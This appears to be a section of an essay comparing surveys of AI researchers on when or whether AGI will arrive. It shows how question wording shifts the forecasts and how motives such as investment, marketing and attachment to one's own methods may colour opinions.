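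AAAI's survey is older than the mathematical results and ARC-AGI-3 scores of 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. Fifty-two per cent thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, 19 per cent thought current methods were enough, and 26 per cent thought they might be. Only four people thought AGI could not be built. Another 23 thought it already existed, but only 20 thought current methods were enough, so at least three people gave inconsistent answers.

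It would be rash to infer that researchers have become more confident in current methods since AAAI's survey, because the samples and questions were different. Wording can greatly affect the answers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers. The researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098, although the two outcomes sound almost the same. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on the previous round, in which 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave a date of 2047 for tasks. The change in wording therefore moved the date by 56 years, compared with a shift of five years over the fourteen months between surveys.

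These figures don't show why people answered as they did. A person who ticks "very unlikely" may have a proof in mind or may work on something else. Surveys also miss people with strong opinions. The philosopher and famous AI critic Hubert Dreyfus told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. At the other extreme, AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies.

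### Explaining opinions by motives

When people don't give their reasons, others may be tempted to guess at their motives. Turing did so in 1950 when he described the "heads in the sand" objection that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we should hope they are impossible. He suspected that intellectuals were especially prone to it because they value the power of thought more highly than other people do, and he thought they needed consolation more than a refutation.

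Researchers may also want their own methods to win. Sutton notes how reluctant they have been to stop building their own knowledge into their systems. De Garis also had a financial stake, because he had invested $100,000 of his own money in Starlab, which had bought one of his machines.

AI companies have an interest in promising AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that many academics regard the companies' forecasts as marketing, and that these forecasts help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, puts progress towards AGI at "70 to 80%". The same article quotes Gary Marcus calling the industry's spending a trillion-dollar bet on a mistaken premise. Marcus has built and sold an AI company, and he has a reputation as a critic to protect.

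None of these motives makes an argument invalid. Van Rooij and colleagues may dislike the AI industry, but they published their proof, and Guerzhoy could look for the gap in it without knowing their feelings. Motives matter more when people have to take someone's word. Brockman's figure comes with no calculation to check, so it is reasonable to ask what OpenAI gains if investors believe it.
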